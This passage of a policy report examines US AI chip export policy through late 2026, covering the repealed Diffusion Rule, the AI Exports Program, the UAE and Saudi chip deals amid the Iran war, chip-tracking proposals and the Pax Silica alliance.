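| One small buyer, per year, without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap after government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| One nationally approved operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same operator in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

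These chips did not count toward the country cap, and several companies could hold national status in the same country. By 2027, a single approved Emirati company could have owned more than six times as many chips as the cap allowed for the entire UAE. The cap mostly pressured buyers to apply for approval and accept the security conditions, which was one of its purposes according to BIS.

Companies based in the United States or a partner country could apply for universal status instead. One approval let them build data centers anywhere outside the bottom tier. They could place no more than 25% of their AI compute outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 of them in the UAE. Gulf states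 could have hosted a lot of American-owned compute, but the largest clusters would have stayed in top-tier countries.

### The control on model weights

Chip controls do little good if a rival can copy the finished model, so BIS created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10^26 operations. Sending these weights abroad would have required a license, with a presumption of approval for partner countries and of denial for all others. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on controlled American chips.

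Companies based in the top tier could use an exception. If OpenAI wanted to run a frontier model in its own data center in Abu Dhabi, it could have moved the weights there without a license by meeting the security conditions. If an Emirati company wanted its own copy of the same weights, BIS would almost certainly have refused. The Emirati company could still have used the model over a network, which the rule did not restrict. (The Commerce Department did restrict that kind of access in June 2026, when it had Anthropic suspend foreign use of two models.)

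BIS exempted all open-weight models. It judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, since there would be little reason to steal its weights when better ones were free. The second exemption was sensible, but it meant that each time any developer, including a Chinese one, released a stronger open-weight model, more closed American models would have dropped out of the control.

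### Objections and repeal

The middle-tier allies objected to the rule. On the day of its release, European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič issued a joint statement criticizing the restrictions on some EU members. They argued that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The tiers also fit poorly with the EU's single market, since a company could have bought chips freely in Germany but faced a cap in Poland. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) criticized the design as a two-tiered world order and predicted that it would backfire. The UAE and Saudi Arabia later negotiated their own chip agreements with the Trump administration.

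Companies did not have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule until May 15, 2025. Shortly before then, BIS told its officials not to enforce it. BIS also promised to formally remove the rule and issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. One reason BIS gave was that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

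The text then stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. In January 2026, BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China by amending a paragraph on license reviews that the Diffusion Rule had rewritten (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

The formal end came on November 19, 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also brought in new controls on remote access. BIS removed the worldwide license requirement, several of the license exceptions and classification 4E091. Morrison Foerster points to two parts that survived:

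- A license exception for manufacturing lets private companies outside the arms-embargoed countries receive advanced chips in order to develop, produce or store such chips, but not to train models on them.
- The foreign direct product rule keeps its worldwide scope, so Washington can later add a license requirement for a new destination without first extending its jurisdiction.

BIS did not replace the tiers with another worldwide system. The country cap, which had caused most of the controversy, never blocked a shipment.

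### The AI Action Plan's alliance

The Trump administration set out its alternative in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which lists more than 90 federal actions. Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach To AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* (2025) describes the plan's international aim as a global AI alliance led by the United States. Allies would adopt American AI, coordinate their export controls with Washington and help counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Executive Order 14320, issued the same month, directed the Commerce Department to promote exports of the whole American AI stack. According to CyberScoop, the order's goals included worldwide adoption of American AI technology, standards and governance models.

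The Diffusion Rule had offered allies access in return for safeguards. The new plan was based on the assumption that countries would move closer to the United States by buying from it. In October 2025, President Trump signed trade agreements with Malaysia, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam that also covered critical minerals. Malaysian companies pledged to buy about $150 billion worth of US semiconductors, aerospace products and data center equipment over five years. Mintz cautions that many of the October arrangements were nonbinding.

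The United States still distrusted some countries that bought its technology. In November 2026, BIS singled out five countries as diversion risks, including Malaysia and Thailand.

### What a full-stack package contains

The Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program in October 2025 by asking companies for advice. It accepted proposals from April 1 to June 30, 2026. The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), from the department's export-promotion agency. A "full-stack" package has to cover five layers:

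1. AI hardware and related infrastructure, such as chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
2. Systems for preparing and labeling data
3. AI models
4. Security for the models and systems
5. Applications for particular uses, such as health care, farming or government administration

A consortium offers the package as a standing product, so it does not need a buyer when it applies. The consortium can have any number of members and any legal form. One member, called the anchor member, submits the proposal and answers to the government. The anchor member must be an American company without a foreign parent. The largest supplier by value in each layer must also belong to the consortium.

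Commerce expects at least 51% of the hardware's value to come from the United States, although it can make exceptions. Americans must normally own and control at least 51% of the company behind a closed model. An open-weight model from another country can qualify if an American company deploys and supports it, unless the model is Chinese. Companies from "countries of concern", such as China, cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners.

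Foreign companies can join, usually in a supporting role. The Commerce Department can occasionally let one supply the models or most of the hardware as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its own country. A French developer could provide the model in a package for France but not in one for Morocco. This gives a government that wants some technological independence a reason to choose an American package, without helping its national champion compete with American companies abroad.

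### Government support and results so far

US diplomats and trade officials present approved packages to foreign buyers. Consortia may also get introductions to foreign governments, referrals to federal lenders and priority in the review of export licenses. Commerce guarantees none of these benefits, and the program does not waive license requirements. If a package includes advanced chips for Kuwait, the exporter has to apply for a license as it would for any other sale, and BIS can refuse.

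The value of a place in the program therefore depends on the destination. Most buyers in Japan or Canada need no license for advanced chips, so a faster review would do little for them. Faster review could matter a great deal in the Gulf or Malaysia, where a delayed license can hold up a data center.

The Commerce Department received 78 applications to the exports program, three times as many as it had expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026). Officials also warned that the Commerce and State Departments were short of staff for this kind of work. Under Commerce's announced schedule, a complete proposal submitted on the last day should have had an answer by late September, but the department did not name the first approved consortia until November 16.

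By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because a presidential order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents. It approved 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) stresses that approval brings government support but is not an export contract. By early December 2026, the program had therefore mainly produced a catalog of packages, each of which still needed a customer and often a license.

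Some of the packages may not deliver any chips to the buyer's country. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that Salesforce's package runs on the company's own cloud architecture and combines data management, AI models and software agents. A government that chose it would use American AI as a service.

On November 30 Commerce opened a second route, for consortia formed around a particular foreign deal. These consortia need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. This will probably suit customers better, since a country that already has a cloud provider or a national language model has little use for the full stack. It also gives up the idea of selling all the layers together.

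### Limits or sales?

The argument for limits is that mistakes are hard to reverse. Washington cannot recall chips after a sale, and a thief can copy model weights to any country in moments. BIS also wanted time to study the risks of each new generation of models before the best weights and largest clusters spread around the world. The think tank CNAS (2025) agreed that compute was America's most defensible advantage and that smuggling was eroding it, but it recommended a narrower policy than the Diffusion Rule. CNAS proposed keeping cap-like restrictions on countries that could overtake the United States, among which it named the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and making small sales easy elsewhere. This would have spared Poland and Portugal, but it would have singled out two rich partners as risks, which a uniform cap avoided.

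Critics of the rule had a good new argument within a week. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes as dramatically lowering the barrier to spreading AI. If a strong model is cheap to build and free to download, a cap on chips will not keep its abilities from anyone. R1 weakened the assumption that Washington could decide how fast advanced AI spread, though compute still had value. The release did not test the rule, since nobody had to comply yet and the rule left the controls on China as they were.

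Supporters of sales worry more about who will build the world's AI infrastructure. William Kimmitt, the Commerce official in charge of the program, said in the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that American leadership depends on exporting AI to allies. Switching is expensive once a government has trained its staff on one country's systems and written software for them, so a government that Washington turns away may become a Chinese supplier's customer for decades.

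This danger is still fairly distant for chips, because Huawei's output is so far below Nvidia's that it could not replace most of the American sales that a cap would block. Reliance on Chinese models is a more immediate possibility, and selling chips does not prevent it, since a buyer can run a free Chinese model in a data center full of Nvidia hardware. The full-stack package was supposed to address this by including an American model, but buyers can take only the layers they want.

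*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the program must serve as economic statecraft rather than simply approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Commerce favors proposals for markets where American support could sway a buyer considering Chinese technology. But it does not rank proposals or limit how many it approves, so nothing forces it to concentrate on those markets.

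The program also requires very little of the countries that buy. Its conditions apply to the sellers, and a customer's government can receive an offer without adopting export controls or stopping diversion. If the AI Action Plan's alliance is to include such duties, Washington must obtain them outside the program. It must also decide separately how many chips each country can have, now that there is no published cap. Countries that want very large numbers negotiate individually, as Qatar did for the tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

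## The US agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

In Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025, President Trump unveiled plans for an AI campus several times larger than anything the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single Emirati company build. Companies would have had to start complying with the rule that same day. Saudi Arabia had reached its own agreement with the United States earlier that week. In both deals, the Gulf state supplies energy, land and capital, and the United States provides access to chips, cloud services and models.

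The Middle East Institute argues that the United States needs Gulf energy and money to build more compute, while the Gulf needs guaranteed access to American chips and engineers. The six Gulf states generated about 756 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, an average of 86 gigawatts. A 5-gigawatt campus running all year would use about 6% of that. The region also has four of the world's ten largest sovereign wealth funds, so it can pay for data centers before they have customers.

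### G42 and Microsoft

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the Emirati side of the exchange. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42 used to rely partly on Chinese equipment, and it had to give that up before the US government would trust it with large numbers of American chips.

TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes the first step, in which G42 removed its Huawei hardware and moved work onto Microsoft's Azure cloud. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. The two companies signed a binding assurance agreement, which they developed in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. It covers cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible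 AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

This made Microsoft the inspector of a company it partly owns and sells to. Microsoft sees more of G42's operations than a government official could, and it would suffer if its technology reached China. But it also earns money from G42 and has little reason to look for problems. TNW reported that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its Chinese ties.

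### The Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE

The United States and the UAE named their May 2025 agreement the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Its main project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42 leads the project's consortium. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centers of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

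G42 is building the first gigawatt of the campus, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Construction began in 2025, and the partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts (MW) in 2026. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models.

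TNW reports that the partnership permits up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year. This was a political ceiling, and exporters still needed licenses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department cleared G42 to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300-class systems, which is 7% of one year's ceiling if each system counts as one chip. A GB300 is more than twice as powerful as an H100, so this approval alone would still have used up the earlier Diffusion Rule's entire three-year cap for the UAE.

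In May 2026, a year after the US and UAE presidents unveiled the campus, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived. The embassy has not published the size of the batch.

### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, a state-backed company that belongs to the Public Investment Fund (the kingdom's main sovereign wealth fund) and the oil company Aramco. In May 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply Humain with 18,000 chips. That November, the Commerce Department gave Humain an approval of the same size as G42's.

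Humain has spread its orders among suppliers more than G42 has. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that systems with AMD's MI355X chips are serving customers in the kingdom. Humain, AMD and Cisco plan to add up to 250 MW from 2027 and to reach up to 1 GW by 2030. In October 2026 Humain announced up to 84 MW of new Nvidia capacity in Saudi Arabia. An unnamed American customer is expected to take 50 MW, more than half of it, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

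The announced Saudi totals are much larger than the orders. Humain says it will build more than 6 GW of data center capacity and is trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *Gulf data center projects move ahead despite war risks* (2026). MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that Humain and the developer DataVolt have started on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW at Oxagon on the Red Sea coast.

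Two loans that Humain signed on November 8, 2026, indicate how far the project has progressed. *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that the smaller loan, of up to $293 million, pays for the chips in about 25 MW of data centers. The larger one, of up to $373 million, pays for substations and transmission lines that could supply up to 1 GW. Nexithon Technologies interprets this split as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. Another, simpler explanation is that it makes sense to buy the chips last, because they lose their value within a few years, while a substation takes years to build and lasts for decades.

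### How much of it exists

Announcements of these projects often mix up proposed capacity with capacity that customers can use. The table separates the two as of December 2026.

| Project | Announced | Licensed | Delivered | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE (May 2025) | 35,000 GB300-class systems for G42 (November 2025); G42 needs no license from July 10, 2026 to April 6, 2027 | First Nvidia batch by May 2026; size not public | None yet; buildings for 200 MW finished (December 2026) |
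| Humain with Nvidia | 18,000 chips (May 2025); up to 84 MW more (October 2026) | 35,000 GB300-class systems (November 2025) | No public figure; deliveries for the 84 MW planned from late 2026 | No public figure |
| Humain with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | No public figure | MI355X systems; number not public | First systems serving customers (September 2026); size not public |
| Humain with DataVolt, Oxagon | 1.5 GW | No public figure | None reported | None; first 100 MW under construction |

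The most recent source, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* (December 2026), reported that G42's data center company, Khazna, had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus and was about to start commissioning, the testing before normal operation. The UAE Embassy promises 500 MW in 2026 on its website, but the campus cannot meet that target.

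EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that Humain expects to run about 27,000 chips on 84 MW, or roughly 320 per megawatt. At that rate, the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi, which make up 4% of the campus, have room for about 64,000 chips, and the full campus would hold 1.6 million. Filling it would take a little over three years at the ceiling of 500,000 chips a year, if all of them went there.

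Apart from these projects, American cloud companies were already running data centers in the Gulf, and some of those became targets in 2026.

### The 2026 Iran war

The war began in February 2026. After US and Israeli airstrikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf neighbors that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters reports that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

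In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran targeted during the war.

Emirati officials have since been reconsidering the whole design, which was originally a single campus of 10 square miles. Reuters' sources now expect the first phase to go ahead there with better protection against air attack, and the rest to become a network of data centers across the country. The officials are considering interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. Some buildings may go underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, may go inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that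 it continuously reviews the project's details.

Dispersing the campus across smaller sites protects it but makes it less useful for training frontier models. Smaller sites can still answer users' requests, because each request needs only a few chips. Training is harder to split up, and in the experiment that Belfield cites, distributed training took roughly twice as long. A UAE with ten sites would therefore be a good place to run American models but a worse place to train them, which some in Washington may prefer. Each site would also have its own perimeter to guard and inspect.

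Some Gulf governments had been counting on American data centers to bring American protection, an idea the war has also tested. Amazon's presence did not keep Iran from striking, and Stargate's American partners may have made the site a more attractive target. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official, called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had marketed themselves as safe havens.

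Investors have not left, however. Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that the UAE and Saudi Arabia were pressing ahead, and Humain says its plans are on schedule. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported that Amazon still intended to open a Saudi cloud region in 2026.

### Better terms for the UAE

The war also helped the UAE get chips more easily. On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the country from Country Group D:4, where it had been with the other five Gulf states, to A:5, the group that qualifies for the most license exceptions. BIS credits the UAE with a key role in Operation Epic Fury, the American military operation against Iran, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). TNW cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the war began.

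Membership of A:5 normally removes the license requirement for AI chips. BIS kept it for the UAE and then exempted buyers on an approved list, provided that every end user of the shipment is on the list too. The list has three parts:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

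Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs objected to press coverage that described American technology as license-free for the whole country. BIS expects only about 50 fewer license applications a year, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips, so that number is a poor measure of how much compute the rule affects.

A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives no role to the Defense and Energy departments, which normally help review export licenses. BIS also promised to look favorably on applications that involve MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company.

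Saudi Arabia did not get a similar rule. It remains in D:4, and Humain has to apply for licenses.

### What the Gulf states owe

The UAE's obligations are easier to trace than Saudi Arabia's, because the July rule and the embassy's statements spell many of them out.

When the two governments unveiled the campus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate its data centers and sell American-managed cloud services across the region. Similarly, eight of the ten companies on the July list are American, and their approvals have no end date. The approvals for the other two, G42 and Core42, expire on April 6, 2027. To keep them, the two companies must become US companies by then or apply again.

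TNW cites a Bloomberg report that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies and might instead set up a new company in the United States, but had made no final decision. American companies also need a place on the list, which BIS can amend at any time, so TNW goes too far in arguing that American ownership is the only structure that would never need renewing. The chips would also remain within the Emirati state's reach under a new owner.

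**Matching investment.** The UAE has promised to invest in American AI infrastructure as it builds its own, and it reaffirmed this when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the rules, according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The commitment is part of a wider pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. BIS did not explain what counts as matching investment. Bloomberg Government's *UAE's AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026) describes a small example of Emirati expansion, in which Core42 rented 20 MW in a converted Minneapolis office building. Renting space is different from paying for a new data center, however. The condition costs the UAE less than a fee would, because it owns what it invests in and collects the returns.

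Regulated American chips must run inside G42's Regulated Technology Environment. G42 screens staff, restricts physical and network access, keeps continuous logs and separates regulated systems from others. It draws on the US government's standard catalog of security controls. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* also mentions regular audits.

Buyers on the July list are still subject to US rules on forbidden end uses and end users, so G42 could not resell chips to a Chinese company's Emirati subsidiary without a license. Renting out remote access to chips was harder to police because the US rules on it were looser until November 2026.

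### Checking where the chips are

BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities on suspicious trade. An officer can check serial numbers at a warehouse or data center, but this is slow on a campus with hundreds of thousands of chips and shows only what was there on the day of the visit.

In February 2026, G42 announced plans to build a "common operating picture" that would continuously show the location, control and authorized use of the American chips in its data centers. The system would also use cryptography to track work on the clusters down to the level of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. US officials could then look for unauthorized customers. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reported that Helberg described the project to Congress as a voluntary pilot and a potential model for other large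 companies.

At a meeting of US and UAE officials in late March, the United States acknowledged that the Regulated Technology Environment was already operational but said that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" a common operating picture, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The embassy now says that G42 is piloting it.

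The idea is promising, and few companies have offered a foreign government this much visibility. But G42 would run the system used to check it, and a dishonest operator could leave some chips out of the display or register a customer under a false name. The token record can show how much work a customer did, but not who was behind the account. American officials would need their own way to verify the information.

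For location, they could use the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than 300 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most

300 × *t* ÷ 2 = 150*t* kilometers

from the server. A chip that answers a server in Abu Dhabi within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometers, so it cannot be in China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers away. A late reply proves nothing, since a congested network also causes delays. The method fails if someone manages to extract the key, because another machine near the server could then answer in the chip's place.

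Some members of Congress want to make such checks mandatory. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location verification on exported advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law. The requirement would cover every buyer, not just the one Emirati company that has promised such checks. Exporters would also have to report chips found in the wrong place or tampered with.

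Critics of the Gulf deals worry most that Chinese developers will rent chips in places like Abu Dhabi. Even a perfect location check would miss this, because the chips would be where they should be. To catch it, inspectors have to know what goes in and out of the data center.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do that. Inspectors would put a tap on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would compute hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. An auditor could later pick some of the traffic and demand the original data. The operator could not substitute a harmless file, because its fingerprint would not match. A separate facility would then check the data for violations without revealing it to the auditor.

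This would suit the Gulf well because neither side would have to trust the other's processors. But it is still a research proposal, and it works only if the inspectors find every wire, which gets harder if the UAE spreads its campus over many sites.

### Close allies only, or American technology everywhere?

CNAS recommended cap-like limits for the UAE and Saudi Arabia after the Diffusion Rule, but Washington expanded their access to chips instead. The minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee say that repealing the rule let the UAE receive three or four times as many advanced chips as before. The debate over whether this was wise is mainly about leakage, surveillance and bargaining power.

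Critics fear that Chinese companies will gain access to the chips. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports their concern that G42 could end up renting its computing power to Beijing. Thani Al Zeyoudi, the Emirati foreign trade minister, has dismissed warnings that Gulf chips open a route to China. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the July rule inaccurate.

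G42 has a lot to lose, since a single proven leak could end its access. Smuggling chips out of a campus that American companies help to run would also be difficult and conspicuous. Rented compute is less well protected, because a customer can hide behind a shell company and G42's main safeguard against that is still a pilot. Finishing the pilot before exempting G42 from licenses would have been more prudent, although the April 2027 expiry date gives Washington a chance to correct this.

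Surveillance gets less attention in the official documents. The July rule lets every UAE government agency, including the police and intelligence services, buy advanced chips without a license, and it sets no conditions on how they treat the country's population. G42's tracking system would check for violations of export rules, but a government can monitor dissidents without violating those rules.

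Supporters of wider exports can answer that a US refusal to sell would not prevent surveillance, because China also sells AI systems. Huawei opened an AI data center in Riyadh in 2023. An American cloud company can at least refuse a customer or close an account. This is a fair argument for having American companies run the data centers, but a much less convincing one for selling chips directly to a security ministry, since nobody outside the ministry could then see how the chips were used.

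The two sides of the debate also disagree about who has more bargaining power. The Middle East Institute argues that China cannot yet deliver chips for gigawatt-scale data centers abroad, which gives the United States a limited time to lock the Gulf into its technology. The same fact supports a harder bargain. If the UAE cannot get a comparable cluster elsewhere, Washington could ask for stronger checks before it agrees, and the UAE would probably accept them. Washington could also ask for more with each new generation of chips.

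TNW points out that each of the UAE's concessions has earned it a permission that expires. The UAE gave up Huawei, opened its data centers to monitoring and supported the United States in a war, yet G42 still cannot be sure it can buy chips after April 2027. That is a poor basis for financing a campus that will take years to fill. The United States keeps its leverage by making access uncertain, but too much uncertainty would weaken the Gulf states' reason for choosing American technology.

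The UAE also has leverage, some of it controversial. MGX used a stablecoin from World Liberty Financial, a company with ties to the Trump family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon also bought 49% of World Liberty Financial shortly before Trump returned to office. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren denounced the July rule and called for Lutnick to testify. Helberg denied that the purchase had bought the UAE access, saying that the United States wants to export chips anyway, and TNW notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct. Other governments will be less willing to accept the conditions of any future bloc if they suspect that some members got in by other means.

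### From two deals to a Gulf bloc

The UAE and Saudi Arabia negotiated separately and got different terms. The Middle East Institute proposes replacing these separate agreements with a formal US-GCC AI compact. Washington would designate the Gulf states as trusted AI allies, speed up their export approvals and clarify how it reviews their investments in American companies. In return, it would gain a large block of compute that runs on American technology and can serve countries that might otherwise turn to China.

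The institute also proposes that the six states pool their compute by linking their data centers into a shared network and coordinating their power grids and regulations. It advises them to build national capacity first, because they would lose their head start if they waited for all six to agree, and to connect it later to avoid the costly fragmentation that the institute sees in Europe. In time, the network could also serve Egypt, Jordan, Iraq and perhaps Pakistan. The institute expects the result to be a third global center of compute after the United States and China.

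A small Gulf state such as Bahrain or Oman would gain the most from the compact, because it could use a frontier-scale cluster without financing one or negotiating for its chips. The compact could also give Washington one set of security rules to enforce instead of six. G42 hopes its tracking system will become a blueprint for the other members of Pax Silica, which the UAE joined in January 2026, and the Gulf would be an obvious place to try it.

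The shared network would be hard to reconcile with current US rules, though. The UAE's exemption depends on an approved list of recipients in the UAE, while buyers in the other five states need licenses. If a Kuwaiti ministry wanted to use chips that G42 had bought under the exemption, someone would have to decide whether the ministry counted as an end user and which country's security rules applied to it. If the six states accepted each other's customers automatically, a Chinese company could gain access by opening an account in the state with the weakest screening. A workable compact would need a common customer register that American officials could inspect.

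The two largest members also have reasons to prefer the current arrangement. The UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain compete for the same American partners and customers. The UAE won its new status by itself, and sharing it with Saudi Arabia would give up an advantage. Washington may also prefer the current arrangement, since it can reward or pressure six governments more easily one at a time.

The war has given the Gulf states a new reason to cooperate. If each country had spare capacity in a shared network, a hospital or bank in Bahrain could switch to servers in Saudi Arabia after an attack. But the spare capacity has to exist first. Iran has also already hit data centers in two Gulf states in the same month, so some of the backup would have to be farther away, perhaps in the American data centers that the UAE has promised to help pay for.

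## Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the closest thing to an allied AI bloc with a growing membership. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to compete with China over the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg leads the initiative. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August 2026, including two Gulf states, Qatar and the UAE.

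The group has two founding texts, neither of which guarantees anyone a supply of chips. The first is a declaration from December 2025 that every member signs, and the second is a more specific declaration from November 2026 that ten governments have signed.

### The December 2025 declaration

Helberg had worked out much of the thinking behind Pax Silica years earlier. Bean's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* discusses Helberg's 2021 book *The Wires of War*, which divides technological competition into a "front end", where states fight over information on the internet, and a "back end", where they develop the technology and control its supply chains. Helberg considered the back end, and China's position in it, more important.

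The two-page *Pax Silica Declaration* encourages partnerships on compute and semiconductors, but also on software, frontier models, networks, advanced manufacturing, transport, mineral processing and energy. Its signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and buy more from reliable suppliers. They do not name China, but they object to overcapacity and dumping, which are standard Western complaints about Chinese industry.

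The signatories say they will do four fairly concrete things:

- strengthen investment security, which in practice means screening foreign investors
- take "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market practices
- cooperate in enforcing the policies that each of them already has for protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure
- build trusted networks, including fiber-optic cables and data centers

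Suppose the Japanese government blocks a Chinese company from buying a maker of chip materials in Japan, and the company then makes an offer for a similar firm in Britain. Under the declaration, the Japanese government would have good reason to warn the British government, which would have good reason to listen but could still approve the sale without breaking any promise.

The signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack". This is the only sentence in the declaration that a government could cite when asking for chips, and it would give the request little support because it commits the signatories only to try. The declaration also doesn't define a trusted partner, specify quantities or dates, or mention export licenses, which Washington would have to grant.

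The declaration also lacks a bloc's usual conditions of admission, inspections and procedure for expelling members. Helberg regards this light structure as a strength. *US Unveils PaxPass for AI Goods at Pax Silica Summit* (ANI, 2026) quotes him calling Pax Silica "an action platform" and "not another international bureaucracy". The European Commission has confirmed that the declaration is a political statement and not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026).

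### Who has signed

Sources disagree on the founding members because more governments attended the first meeting than signed the declaration. ITIF lists seven founding signatories. Real Instituto Elcano also includes the Netherlands and the UAE in the original alliance, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) puts the number of signatories at eleven. The Netherlands and the UAE took part in the December meeting, but the UAE signed a month later and the Netherlands in June. Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD attended as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*.

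| Date of signing | Signatories |
|---|---|
| December 12, 2025 | Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United States |
| January 2026 | Qatar, UAE |
| February 2026 | India |
| Before the June 2026 summit | Finland, Sweden |
| Around the June 2026 summit | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama |

The table includes 21 of the 25 signatories counted by ITIF. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* also gives 25. Tao reports that Helberg counted 24 in late June.

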